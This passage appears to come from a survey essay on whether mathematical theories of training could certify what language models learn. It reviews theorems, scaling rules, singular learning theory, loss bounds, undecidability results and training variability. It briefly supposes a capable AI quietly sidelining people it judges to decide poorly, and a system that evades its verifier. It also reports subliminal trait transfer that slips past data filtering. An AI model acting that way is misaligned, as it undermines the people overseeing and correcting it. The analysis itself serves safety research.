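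This is much closer to real training than gradient flow, but Cohen and colleagues call their derivation informal and justify it with experiments rather than a proof. They also compute the gradient from the whole training set at every step, whereas developers of language models use small random batches, and finding the corresponding equation for random batches is an open problem. A certificate would need a bound on how far the real weights can stray from the flow. It would also require solving the new equation for the network in question, which is harder than solving gradient flow.

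The choice between solutions matters for the learned algorithm if those solutions behave differently. In the two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$, gradient flow from $(2,0)$ ends at $(2.06,0.49)$, where the sharpness is 4.47. With $\eta=0.5$ the threshold is 4, so gradient descent can't settle there and ends near $(1.46,0.68)$ instead. Both networks compute $f(x)=x$, so the step size doesn't change the learned function. In a large network, however, flatter solutions may generalise differently. Simon and colleagues list as an open question how this preference for low curvature affects the features a network learns.

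### More than one round of training

Nearly all the theorems assume that training uses a single loss throughout. Developers first train large language models to predict text, then train them further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own outputs, so the later training examples depend on what the model already does. A theorem about this later training would also have to start from the weights that the earlier training produced, and no current theorem describes such weights for a language model. The details of these weights matter because two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to the same change in their weights.

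Huang and colleagues' theorem about following a value covers a simple case of repeated training. Where their network generalises only to moderately longer problems, they let it solve such problems and then train it on its own solutions. In the permutation experiment, it learned from correct solutions of length 5, then from its own solutions of lengths 10, 20 and 40. They prove that enough rounds extend the network to the longest problems the setting allows. This works because the network's solutions are still correct at the next length, so it never learns from its own mistakes. The scheme uses no reward, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the solutions a network learns from are correct. Simon and colleagues consider it an open question whether solvable models of deep networks can be usefully applied to reinforcement learning at all.

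### Ten assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Large-model training | Best relaxation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Softmax attention | Softmax proofs, such as Yang and colleagues on word pairs | Many ordinary softmax layers trained together |
| Merged query and key matrices | Usually separate matrices | Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues train them separately | Separate matrices in deep networks |
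| One layer | Many layers, each with an MLP | Huang and colleagues on products of $k$ inputs | Trainable MLPs and ordinary attention masks |
| Chosen starting weights | Random weights | Random starts in the proofs about word pairs and repeated tokens | Both proofs prescribe the scale of the weights |
| Staged training | All weights train together | Stages emerge by themselves in the same two proofs | Both concern a single layer |
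| Unlimited data | A finite dataset | Finite samples in the proofs about word pairs and products | Samples of real text |
| Infinitely small steps | Finite steps | Cohen and colleagues' central flow | A rigorous error bound |
| Plain gradient descent | Adaptive optimisers with random batches | Regis and Chewi's flows for Adam and AdamW | Random batches |
| Synthetic data | Text, code and images | Chen and colleagues see the predicted stages on real text | A proof whose assumptions text satisfies |
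| A single loss | Text prediction, then further training | Huang and colleagues' self-training | Rewards, and a theorem that connects the rounds |

The table makes the relaxations look more complete than they are, because they come from different theorems. The proof about word pairs covers simultaneous training of all the attention matrices, but only in a one-layer model. The proof about products allows many layers but fixes the MLP and imposes the stages. Certifying a large model requires a single theorem whose assumptions all hold for that model, and these results can't simply be added together to produce one. Still, they show that none of the technical simplifications is indispensable to every proof.

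### Why data are the hardest case

Most of these assumptions concern choices that developers make. If a theorem needed smaller training steps or a particular kind of attention, a developer who wanted the certificate could train the model that way and accept the drawbacks. The assumption that data follow a normal distribution is an exception, because developers can select training texts but can't make human language follow that distribution.

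The conclusions also depend heavily on the data. In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, the variety of the gaps determined whether the network learned the general rule or a shortcut. In the work of Huang and colleagues, the difference between rotations and permutations limited the length of the problems a network could solve, and in that of Chen and colleagues, a tiny difference between rare tokens allowed training to continue. A summary such as the size of the dataset would show none of these features. Proving a theorem about text would require knowing which features of text matter in this way, and nobody knows this for most abilities of language models.

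Simon and colleagues point out that some regularities recur across text and image datasets. For instance, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and both text and images have a hierarchical structure. Simon and colleagues also suggest that networks often learn from a small number of statistics of their data. If so, a theorem could state its assumptions as quantities that researchers can measure in a training set, without needing a complete description of language.

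The first stage of training in the work of Chen and colleagues is an example, because the direction in which the embeddings grow depends only on token frequencies, which anyone can count. The proof covers only their artificial sequences, but they also observed the predicted stages when training on WikiText and TinyStories, two collections of English text. However, a network that has learned only token frequencies can't do much. Its later algorithms depend on relations between words, and it is much less clear what to count.

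Some critics conclude that theorists have been studying the wrong thing and need a theory of data. They argue that the mathematics of training is now sophisticated but has little bearing on the most capable models. If the important complexity lay in architecture and optimisation, they reason, this mathematics should have explained more by now. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method does well on every conceivable dataset. A language model that generalises must therefore be exploiting structure that its training data share with the new task.

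Simon and colleagues reply that we need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it. The no-free-lunch theorem supports them, because structure in the data helps only a learner biased towards using it. In the modular-addition experiments of Wang and colleagues, a little weight decay determined whether the network memorised wrong labels or learned to add. Since the data were of the same kind in both cases, a theory of data alone could not have predicted the difference.

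The inference from theory's poor record is also weaker than it looks, because theorems about training still leave out much of the architecture and most of the optimiser. These omissions, as well as the assumptions about data, could explain why the results have not carried over to large models. The failure of one kind of theory also doesn't show that another will succeed. The critics are right, however, that relaxing the other assumptions in the table would not be enough. A theorem that covered a hundred softmax layers trained with AdamW on random batches, but assumed that words were independent draws from a fixed distribution, would still not certify any language model.

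## Weaker guarantees that reach larger models

The theorems that identify a network's algorithm need a detailed description of its data, and nobody has such a description for human language. Optimists reply that weaker results can still apply to large models. A developer can predict a language model's final loss without knowing how the model adds two numbers, just as an engineer can predict the pressure in a boiler without tracking each molecule of steam. These results need fewer assumptions, but they also establish less. A loss prediction, for example, doesn't identify the algorithm or objective the model learned, which a certificate would have to do.

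### The case for learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon and colleagues, makes the most ambitious version of this argument. It argues for learning mechanics, a theory modelled on physics that would start from the equations of training, predict measurable quantities, and leave out most of the detail, because a theory that included everything would be useless. The paper argues that five kinds of research already point towards such a theory: solvable models, simplifying limits, empirical laws, a theory of the settings that developers choose, and regularities shared by very different networks.

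The solvable models include linear networks with many layers, which learn the strongest patterns in their data first. The two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$ shows why. If the target is $f(x)=sx$ and both weights start at the same small value, gradient flow changes the product $p=uv$ at the rate $2p(s-p)$. Starting from $p=0.001$, the product reaches half its final value at time 1.9 when $s=2$ and at time 3.5 when $s=1$. With suitable data and starting weights, a larger linear network behaves like a collection of such pairs, one for each pattern, and learns the patterns one after another. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

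Other results concern networks whose width, the number of neurons in a layer, is infinite. Theorists obtain one of two limits, depending on how the starting weights shrink as the width grows. In the "lazy" limit, the weights hardly move, and training reduces to a kind of linear regression whose average test error theorists can calculate. In the "rich" limit, the network's internal features change during training, as they do in most useful networks. The two-weight network shows a similar contrast. From $(10,0)$, gradient flow ends near $(10.0005,\,0.1)$, so $u$ is practically constant and training only fits $v$. From $(0.1,0)$, both weights end close to 1. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly lazy, which would make it easier to analyse than the training before it. Many theorists believe that finite networks are in general noisy approximations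 to infinite ones, but nobody has made this belief precise.

The best-known empirical laws are the scaling laws that developers use to forecast a language model's final loss. In one fit, the part of the loss that depends on data falls by about 23% each time the amount of data doubles. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of these laws from a dataset and an architecture.

The evidence for shared regularities is more mixed. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, produce nearly the same image from the same noise whether they use transformers or convolutional networks. The internal representations of different networks also seem to become more alike as the networks improve, though this depends on how researchers measure similarity. If large models converged on the same mechanisms, studying one would teach us about the others. But when Zhong and colleagues changed the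 attention in their networks, the networks switched between the clock and the pizza algorithm, so networks that perform equally well don't necessarily use the same algorithm.

Simon and colleagues hope the theory will help with safety by identifying the important variables and mechanisms in large models, because governments can hardly regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also expect that people will have to oversee AI systems and will need a theory they can understand themselves.

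They concede that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off. In the meantime, they expect "local theories" of single components to be useful, and point to rules for scaling hyperparameters (the settings of architecture and training), new optimisers, and methods that trace a model's output to its training examples. They don't think that decades without a theory prove much, because deep learning has only recently become successful, researchers can now test ideas quickly, and other major sciences also took decades to develop.

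### Learning rates that carry over to wider models

The clearest practical success is a rule for choosing the learning rate. Finding a good value by trial and error takes a lot of compute on a large model, and the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

To see why, consider a neuron that multiplies each of $n$ inputs, all either 1 or −1, by its own weight and adds up the results. An optimiser such as Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. To raise the output, it increases the weights on the positive inputs and decreases those on the negative ones. All $n$ changes push the output in the same direction, so it rises by about $n\eta$. With $\eta=0.001$, one step changes the output by 0.1 if the neuron has 100 inputs, and by 10 if it has 10,000. The neuron with 10,000 inputs needs a learning rate of 0.00001 to keep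 the change at 0.1.

Theorists generalise this calculation by writing each hyperparameter as a constant times a power of the width:

$$\eta=\eta_0\,n^{c}$$

For the neuron above, $c=-1$. In a whole network, the exponents must keep training from stalling or blowing up as the width goes to infinity. Every choice that avoids both problems leads to either the lazy or the rich limit. The choice that leads to the rich limit is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. A developer who uses it can tune $\eta_0$ on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and reuse the value on a wide one. In an experiment with transformers of several widths trained on WikiText-2, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP.

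The theory assumes infinite width, so it doesn't fully explain why the method works on real models. The method helps developers only if the best settings stop changing at widths that take little compute to train. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. They also describe extensions of the method to deeper networks.

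Like the loss forecasts, learning-rate transfer helps developers control how well training goes, but it gives them no information about which solution training finds. A developer could use it equally well to train a wide network that learns Kawata and colleagues' positional shortcut or one that learns an induction head.

### How much the programme gives up

Critics of learning mechanics accept that some theory of this kind may emerge, but doubt that it will be broad or useful enough to be called a theory of deep learning. They point out that it isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. Even moderate proposals for reverse engineering networks are more ambitious in this respect. The critics also consider its practical yield small, because theorists have so far mostly derived facts that experimenters already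 knew. Learning-rate transfer is the main exception, but developers could have found the rule by experiment or with a simple toy model.

The point about auditing is correct, and Simon and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and want to combine it with mechanistic interpretability. The comparison with physics also fits boilers better than objectives. A boiler bursts when the pressure gets too high, and pressure is an average, but a harmful objective may hardly affect any average.

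The complaint about toy models is less convincing. The neuron with $n$ inputs is a toy model, but it correctly predicts how to train a large network, which makes it useful theory. The complaint does show that this success is weak evidence for the more elaborate mathematics. Theorists also have no comparable result about what a large model has learned.

### Complexity and the choice between solutions

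Singular learning theory comes closer to that question because it compares the solutions that fit a set of data. Sumio Watanabe has developed it over more than two decades, and researchers in developmental interpretability use it to study training as a series of transitions between kinds of solution. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, measures how complex a solution is.

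If the loss near a minimum is $w^2$, the weights with a loss below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ form an interval whose length is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$, the minimum is flatter and the length is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which shrinks more slowly as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. These exponents, ½ and ¼, are the local learning coefficients of the two minima. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in $d$ weights has a coefficient of $d/2$. The two-weight network has a coefficient of only ½ instead of 1, because moving along the curve $uv=1$ doesn't change the loss. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that its weights need little precision.

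The theory applies this measure to Bayesian inference. One starts with a prior distribution over the weights, and the data shift probability towards weights that predict them well. Let $U$ and $V$ be two regions of weights, each around its own solution. After $n$ samples, the odds between them are approximately

$$\log\frac{P(U)}{P(V)}\approx n\,(\ell_V-\ell_U)+(\lambda_V-\lambda_U)\log n$$

where $\ell$ is a solution's average loss on the samples. The difference in loss counts in proportion to $n$, but the difference in complexity only in proportion to $\log n$, so accuracy wins in the end. With limited data, a simpler solution can still win. If $U$ has a loss that is higher by 0.01 and a coefficient that is lower by 10, it is the more probable region until $n$ reaches about 9,100.

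In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) see a danger for alignment in this result, because training could settle on a simplification of the intended behaviour even if only the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss. They add that compressing a finished model to fit on a phone or a robot also trades accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

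When two solutions give the same outputs on every training input, as in a supervised version of the CoinRun problem, their losses cancel in the formula and the odds in favour of the simpler solution grow like $n^{\lambda_V-\lambda_U}$. If the coefficients differ by 2, those odds are roughly a million to one after a thousand samples, and more data of the same kind increase them.

A theorem like this about real training would help with certification, but the existing results are mostly about the Bayesian posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that the posterior makes most probable. In the two-weight network, the posterior spreads along the whole curve $uv=1$, but gradient flow ends at a point that depends on the starting weights, however much data there is.

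The evidence that the theory carries over to gradient descent is experimental. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers trained for in-context regression. The transformers first approached a solution that generalised, with a lower estimated coefficient, and later converged to one that memorised the training tasks, with a higher coefficient. The formula predicts this order if more training steps have a similar effect to more samples. Studies of small transformer language models also found that they progressed from simple to complex patterns. The models first learned which word tends to follow which, then longer word sequences, and later induction and the matching of nested brackets.

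This makes the coefficient a promising way to detect that a network's solution has changed. The coefficient alone doesn't identify the solution, because very different algorithms can have the same coefficient. Using the formula for the odds also requires first knowing which two solutions to compare.

### From data to structure to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory in a broader argument about alignment. They argue that networks that perform equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere because their internal structure differs, and that this structure reflects patterns in the training data. Most alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or training on human preferences, change what the model learns from, so developers control its structure only indirectly. The paper concludes that aligning powerful systems requires understanding how data shape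 structure and how structure shapes generalisation.

The data may contain patterns that nobody wants a model to act on. For example, a very capable system might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions. It could then sideline them without openly contradicting them.

One can accept most of this argument and still doubt that understanding is necessary, because people often control processes indirectly without knowing what happens in between, and machine learning itself has advanced this way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of the steam engine. Engineers first built it by trial and error, but as they raised the temperatures and pressures, people died in accidents, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is reasonable for AI systems that will work in unfamiliar conditions, but it shows only that we may need such an understanding. Pepin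 Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of understanding required for safety may be out of reach.

### A bound on the loss of real language models

Researchers can also prove some things about large models without a theory of how they train. For example, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a language model's loss on its training tokens and its loss on new ones.

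The underlying argument relies on counting. Suppose a researcher lists a thousand models before seeing any data, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of performing much better on the training data than it would on new data. The chance that at least one of them does is at most one in a thousand. The researcher can then use the training data to choose a model from the list, by whatever method, and still trust its training loss. Rounding each of a model's $N$ parameters to $b$ bits makes it one of at most $2^{bN}$ possible models. This list is enormous, but with enough training tokens, each model's chance of having a misleading loss is small enough that the argument still works.

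For $D$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$R\ \le\ \hat R+C\log V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+Q,\qquad C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\log 2$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss on new tokens and $\hat R$ is the training loss. $C$ measures the information stored in the model per training token, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and $Q$ is the loss added by rounding. The failure probability $\delta$ also adds a negligible amount to $C$. The term $\sqrt{2C}$ comes from mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions, which keeps the loss on any single token bounded.

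Finzi and colleagues work out a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The gap between the training loss and the loss on new tokens is then at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). A training loss of 2 nats would guarantee a loss below 3.8 on new tokens, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The theorem guarantees that on new tokens this number is at most about 45, out of the 50,000 in the vocabulary.

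The new theorem improves on an earlier bound for language models, which treated whole documents as the samples and required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, severely degrading their performance. It allows tokens to depend on each other, makes no assumption about the optimiser, and contains only quantities that researchers can measure. Finzi and colleagues evaluated it with 4-bit rounding and $\delta=0.01$ on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They used checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter and excluded the largest model because the rounding failed. The bound became tighter as the models grew, mainly because the training loss and its variation between tokens fell.

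They also propose a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on counting parameters. It adds up how far the loss was above its final value at each step of training, and uses the total to limit how much information the model can have absorbed. For the Pythia models, this gives a weaker bound than counting parameters, but the measure grows more slowly than the number of parameters. By extrapolation, it should become the better measure somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

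The theorem's guarantee is limited, even for the loss. It applies to a rounded copy of the model with some random guessing mixed in, not to the original. It also covers only new next tokens drawn for contexts already in the training data, whereas a model that writes text soon creates contexts of its own. The margin of 1.8 nats is wide enough that a model could guess at random on a fifth of the new tokens, match its training loss on the rest, and still satisfy the bound.

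A tighter bound would not identify the algorithm either. The theorem holds for every model on the list at once, so it requires no analysis of training. Two models with the same measured losses and the same rounding error therefore get the same bound, even if one copies tokens with an induction head and the other uses a positional shortcut. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the loss on natural text may matter less than bounding the quality of the text models generate.

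### One step towards the teacher

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) proves a theorem about training that applies to a wide range of networks. The theorem concerns a student network that learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. According to the summary in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026), if the two networks started from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average. This holds whatever inputs the student trains on.

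Consider a network with one trainable weight $u$ and two outputs, $ux$ and $qux$, where $q$ is fixed at 1. A teacher and a student both start with $u=1$. Training on the first output raises the teacher's weight to 1.1, which also changes its second output to $1.1x$. A student that imitates only the second output has to raise $u$, so its first output changes in the same direction as the teacher's. If the student had $q=-1$, it would have to lower $u$, and its first output would move away from the teacher's.

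The general argument is short. Suppose that training has moved the teacher from the shared starting weights by a small vector $d$. This changes its outputs on an input by approximately $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that minimises the squared difference from these outputs takes a step proportional to $J^\top Jd$. To find out whether this step points in the teacher's direction, take its product with $d$:

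$$d^\top J^\top J\,d=\|Jd\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on some loss, then for the same reason a small enough student step won't raise that loss. This weakens the safety argument that a student can't acquire a trait if its training data contain no trace of it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student acquires much, since the product can be zero or tiny. It also covers only the first step, because $J$ has to be the same for both networks. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens in later steps. Their networks had ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained on the ten digit outputs. The student started from the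 same initial weights as the teacher and was trained to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

In these runs, the gradient for imitating the teacher pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the steps. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine below 0.01. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10%, even though the students imitated the three outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem still operates after the first step, at least in this small network.

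The theorem assumes sufficiently small steps but gives no bound on their size. Chauhan and Shah examined this condition by varying the teacher's learning rate in a similar setup. At 0.0003, the teacher classified 94% of digits correctly and the student 54%. At 0.01, the teacher did slightly better, but the student's accuracy fell to chance. The three outputs still carried almost as much information about the digits, so a lack of information can't explain the failure. The student probably failed because the teacher's weights had moved too far from the shared starting point. A certificate would need to include this threshold, which probably differs between architectures.

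Cloud and colleagues also reported the effect in language models. For example, when a teacher model that prefers cats writes sequences of numbers, a student fine-tuned on them may name the cat as its favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found this transfer fragile in models with public weights. It occurred with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, but disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One set of students, fine-tuned with Qwen's default instructions, mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers about favourite animals when given the same instructions, but in 13% without them. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%.

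These findings show how little the theorem predicts about language models, though they don't contradict it. The teachers got their preferences from a prompt, so their weights had not changed, and fine-tuning took many steps. The paper's title also goes further than its evidence, because Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent transfer in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

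## Limits that better mathematics would not remove

Even if theorists could analyse a deep softmax transformer trained with AdamW on random batches of real text, with no idealisations, a sceptic could still object that training can carry out almost any computation, that no algorithm can verify programs in general, that the same recipe can produce different models, and that nobody knows how to write down the intended goal. These objections concern the question itself, so a better proof technique would not answer them. They limit what a certificate can cover and affect how hard it is to check, but none of them rules certificates out.

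### Networks that emulate any learner

A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of its input are 1. If the subset consists of the first and third of three bits, the examples 100 → 1, 010 → 0 and 001 → 1 are enough to identify it. With more bits, an ordinary program can find the subset by solving linear equations.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that a suitable network can also learn parity functions, using stochastic gradient descent that updates the weights after every single example. Their theorem is much more general than this. Whatever an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, some network of moderate size can learn by this kind of training, to nearly the same accuracy. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.)

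Their network is in effect a computer that uses its weights as memory. Some parts do calculations and don't change during training. Other parts produce gradients that change particular weights in a controlled way, so each training step writes to memory. The starting weights don't depend on the function the network has to learn. One starting network can even work for every task that some algorithm solves within a given limit on time and examples.

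A theorem about what gradient training learns in every architecture, from any starting weights, would have to cover this network. It would therefore have to hold for every efficient learning algorithm, so it could establish very little.

The result also depends on the update rule. Abbe and Sandon prove that it fails if each step uses the gradient averaged over the whole data distribution, plus noise. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the averaged gradient contains almost no information about which one is right. Even if the noise is exponentially small, $2^{n/10}$ steps are not enough for $n$ input bits once $n$ is large. Most proofs about training dynamics use the population loss, and for some tasks this simplification evidently changes what a network can learn.

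The best reply to the argument from generality is that nobody trains networks like this one. In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) call its architecture "carefully crafted" and ask what happens with regular architectures and ordinary random starting weights. Their answer depends on symmetry. If a fully connected network starts with independent random weights, shuffling the input positions in the same way throughout the data doesn't affect how well it learns, because the starting weights have the same distribution at every position. A network that can learn one function can therefore learn every shuffled version of it, and if these versions have too little in common, noisy gradient descent can't learn any of them efficiently.

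Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that when each input is 1 or −1, such a network can do noticeably better than always outputting zero if and only if the target correlates with a product of a few of the inputs or of nearly all of them. Two layers are enough for these targets, and adding more doesn't help with any others. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that stochastic gradient descent can't efficiently train such a network to add its inputs modulo 8 if the labels are noisy.

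A theorem about training can be informative and still cover a large family of networks if it uses a property they share. Developers can choose an architecture and a starting distribution that have this property. This argument is weaker for fine-tuning, which starts from weights set by earlier training. Those weights may not have the symmetry of a random start, so theorems that rely on that symmetry don't limit what a pretrained model can learn next.

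### The cost of predicting where training ends

A theorem might also exist in principle but take too much computation to apply. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem of finding any point where gradient descent stops when the variables must stay within a bounded region. Such a point always exists, and it is easy to recognise by taking one more step. But finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD ∩ PLS, and computer scientists believe the hardest problems in that class have no efficient algorithm. This is true even for functions of two variables on a square.

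The result is less discouraging than it sounds because it applies only at extreme precision. Suppose the loss starts at 10, can't fall below zero, and training stops when a step lowers it by less than $\varepsilon$. Training can then take at most about $10/\varepsilon$ steps. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ this is 10,000 steps, so running gradient descent solves the problem. The bound becomes impractically large only when $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small, such as $2^{-100}$. The theorem also concerns finding any stopping point, whereas a certificate needs the one that training reaches from its actual start.

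In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) study the path that the weights take during training. They feed gradient descent one example at a time, in a fixed order that repeats, and choose the examples so that the weights simulate a logic circuit. A weight of 1 means true, −1 means false, and 0 means not yet computed. The circuit's output becomes its next input, so the training run can carry out any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory. Deciding whether the first weight ever becomes positive is therefore PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as working out who wins a generalised version of chess.

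This happens in networks with one hidden layer, and even in support vector machines, a classical method whose loss is convex. For support vector machines, however, a standard theorem guarantees that the weights end up close to one particular point, so it is easy to predict roughly where they end up even though the fine details of their path are intractable. If the learned algorithm depends only on that approximate endpoint, a certificate doesn't need the details.

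All these are worst-case results. Chatziafratis and colleagues let an adversary choose the data and their order. Similarly, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that a hardness result for a whole class of functions implies that gradient descent fails on some target in the class, but it may still learn most targets efficiently. A developer who wants a certificate can avoid bad cases, unless an attacker can plant examples in the training data.

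### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Some writers argue that alignment is impossible to verify because of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as never printing the word "launch". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

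The reason is that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had proved unsolvable. Given any program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ with its output suppressed and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word exactly when $P$ stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether a program prints "launch" could therefore predict whether any program stops.

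*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to a judge function that approves or rejects each output of an AI system. No verifier can decide, for every possible system, whether the judge would approve all its outputs. The paper's example is a system that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

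But the theorem excludes only a method that works for every program, so proofs about particular programs or restricted families of programs remain possible. For example, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the output of their trained regression layer for every possible prompt. Melo and colleagues themselves point out that one can build infinitely many provably aligned systems by combining components that have the right property in ways that preserve it. A training-dynamics proof also covers a restricted family, namely the networks that one training procedure produces. Gradient descent is unlikely to produce a network that runs its own verifier.

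A fixed feed-forward network also always stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has $L$ bits, a verifier can in principle try all $2^L$ inputs and show each output to the judge. The problem is therefore decidable, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

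Rice's theorem doesn't cover claims about which algorithm a program uses. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from the theorem that alignment is undecidable for an AI system that can run any program, but it also notes that the theorem concerns only input-output behaviour and not the internal description of the machine. Two programs that add numbers by different methods have the same behaviour, so the theorem has no bearing on whether we can tell them apart. We can check some internal properties directly, such as whether an attention weight exceeds 0.9 on a given input, by computing them.

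Verifying behaviour remains hard even for very narrow networks. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer. Deciding whether any input in a given box leads to an output in a forbidden region is NP-complete for these networks, so no known method is always fast, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. With six neurons per layer, the problem remains NP-complete for the smooth activations that many modern networks use, even if the verifier may ignore small errors.

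The problem becomes harder when a network runs repeatedly on its own output. It is still NP-complete if the number of repetitions is moderate, provably has no efficient solution in general if the number can be exponentially large, and is undecidable if there is no limit. In the proof, Bournez and colleagues convert an arbitrary program into a network that stores the program's memory in the digits of a few numbers. The undecidable case therefore needs unlimited precision. A real computer rounds its numbers, so a network running on its own output must eventually repeat itself, though this may take an astronomical number of steps.

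This matters for AI agents, which run a language model in a loop. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps. They also suggest a filter that runs the judge function on every output and replaces rejected outputs with a harmless default. Everything the filtered system does then passes the judge function, whatever the network has learned. This guarantee requires no theory of training, but somebody has to write the judge function.

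### The same recipe, different models

No proof can show that a training recipe always produces the same algorithm if it sometimes doesn't. For example, Manir and Rupa's four networks for addition modulo 97 differed only in their random seeds, but stopping them all after 100,000 steps would have left only two that handled unseen sums reliably.

Biderman and colleagues describe similar variation in language models. They cite Sellam and colleagues, who say that even broad findings about a model can depend on the seed. They also cite Juneja and colleagues, who found that clusters of models that generalise differently lie in different basins, or separate low regions, of the loss. Small further training steps would therefore be unlikely to move a model from one cluster to another.

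Some of this variation does not matter for a certificate, such as when two networks run the same algorithm on different neurons. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. This is reasonable when the seed only changes which neurons run the algorithm, but not when it changes which algorithm the network learns.

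Biderman and colleagues distinguish two questions in data attribution, the search for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. One is what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, and the other is about the run that took place. The same distinction applies to certificates.

A certificate about repeated runs gives the probability that a run turns out well, which experiments can estimate for small models. If 100 runs all turn out well, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of runs fail. For a very large model, 100 runs would be far too expensive, so a theorem that gives the probability without them would be valuable.

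Choosing among several trained models can raise the risk of keeping a wrong one, however. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of producing the wrong algorithm. If a developer trains ten models independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is nearly 10%. If wrong models tend to score better on the developer's tests, the model the developer keeps can be wrong almost that often.

Randomness in training is not a fundamental obstacle to certifying a particular run, because the certificate can take the seed as given. Once the seed, data order and arithmetic are fixed, training is deterministic. But predicting the result from the seed may take as much computation as training itself, and in the worst cases that Chatziafratis and colleagues describe, there is probably no efficient shortcut. By the time the prediction was ready, the developer could have trained the model and begun examining its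 weights.

A compromise would be a theorem that starts partway through training. For example, it might show that if the attention link for an induction head is ten times as strong as the link for a shortcut at step 10,000, the final network will use the induction head with probability 99.9%. The developer could measure both links at that step and abandon any run that fails the condition, leaving uncertainty only about what happens afterwards. The analysis of modular addition by He and colleagues similarly uses a neuron's starting weights to predict which frequency will dominate it. For a language model, theorists would first have to find quantities that settle early and determine the algorithm.

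### Writing down the goal

A proof that a model pursues the intended objective needs a formal statement of that objective and an account of the data and situations the model will encounter. If the statement leaves something out, the theorem can be true and the model still behave badly. This problem would remain even if researchers could determine a model's objective uniquely from its weights.

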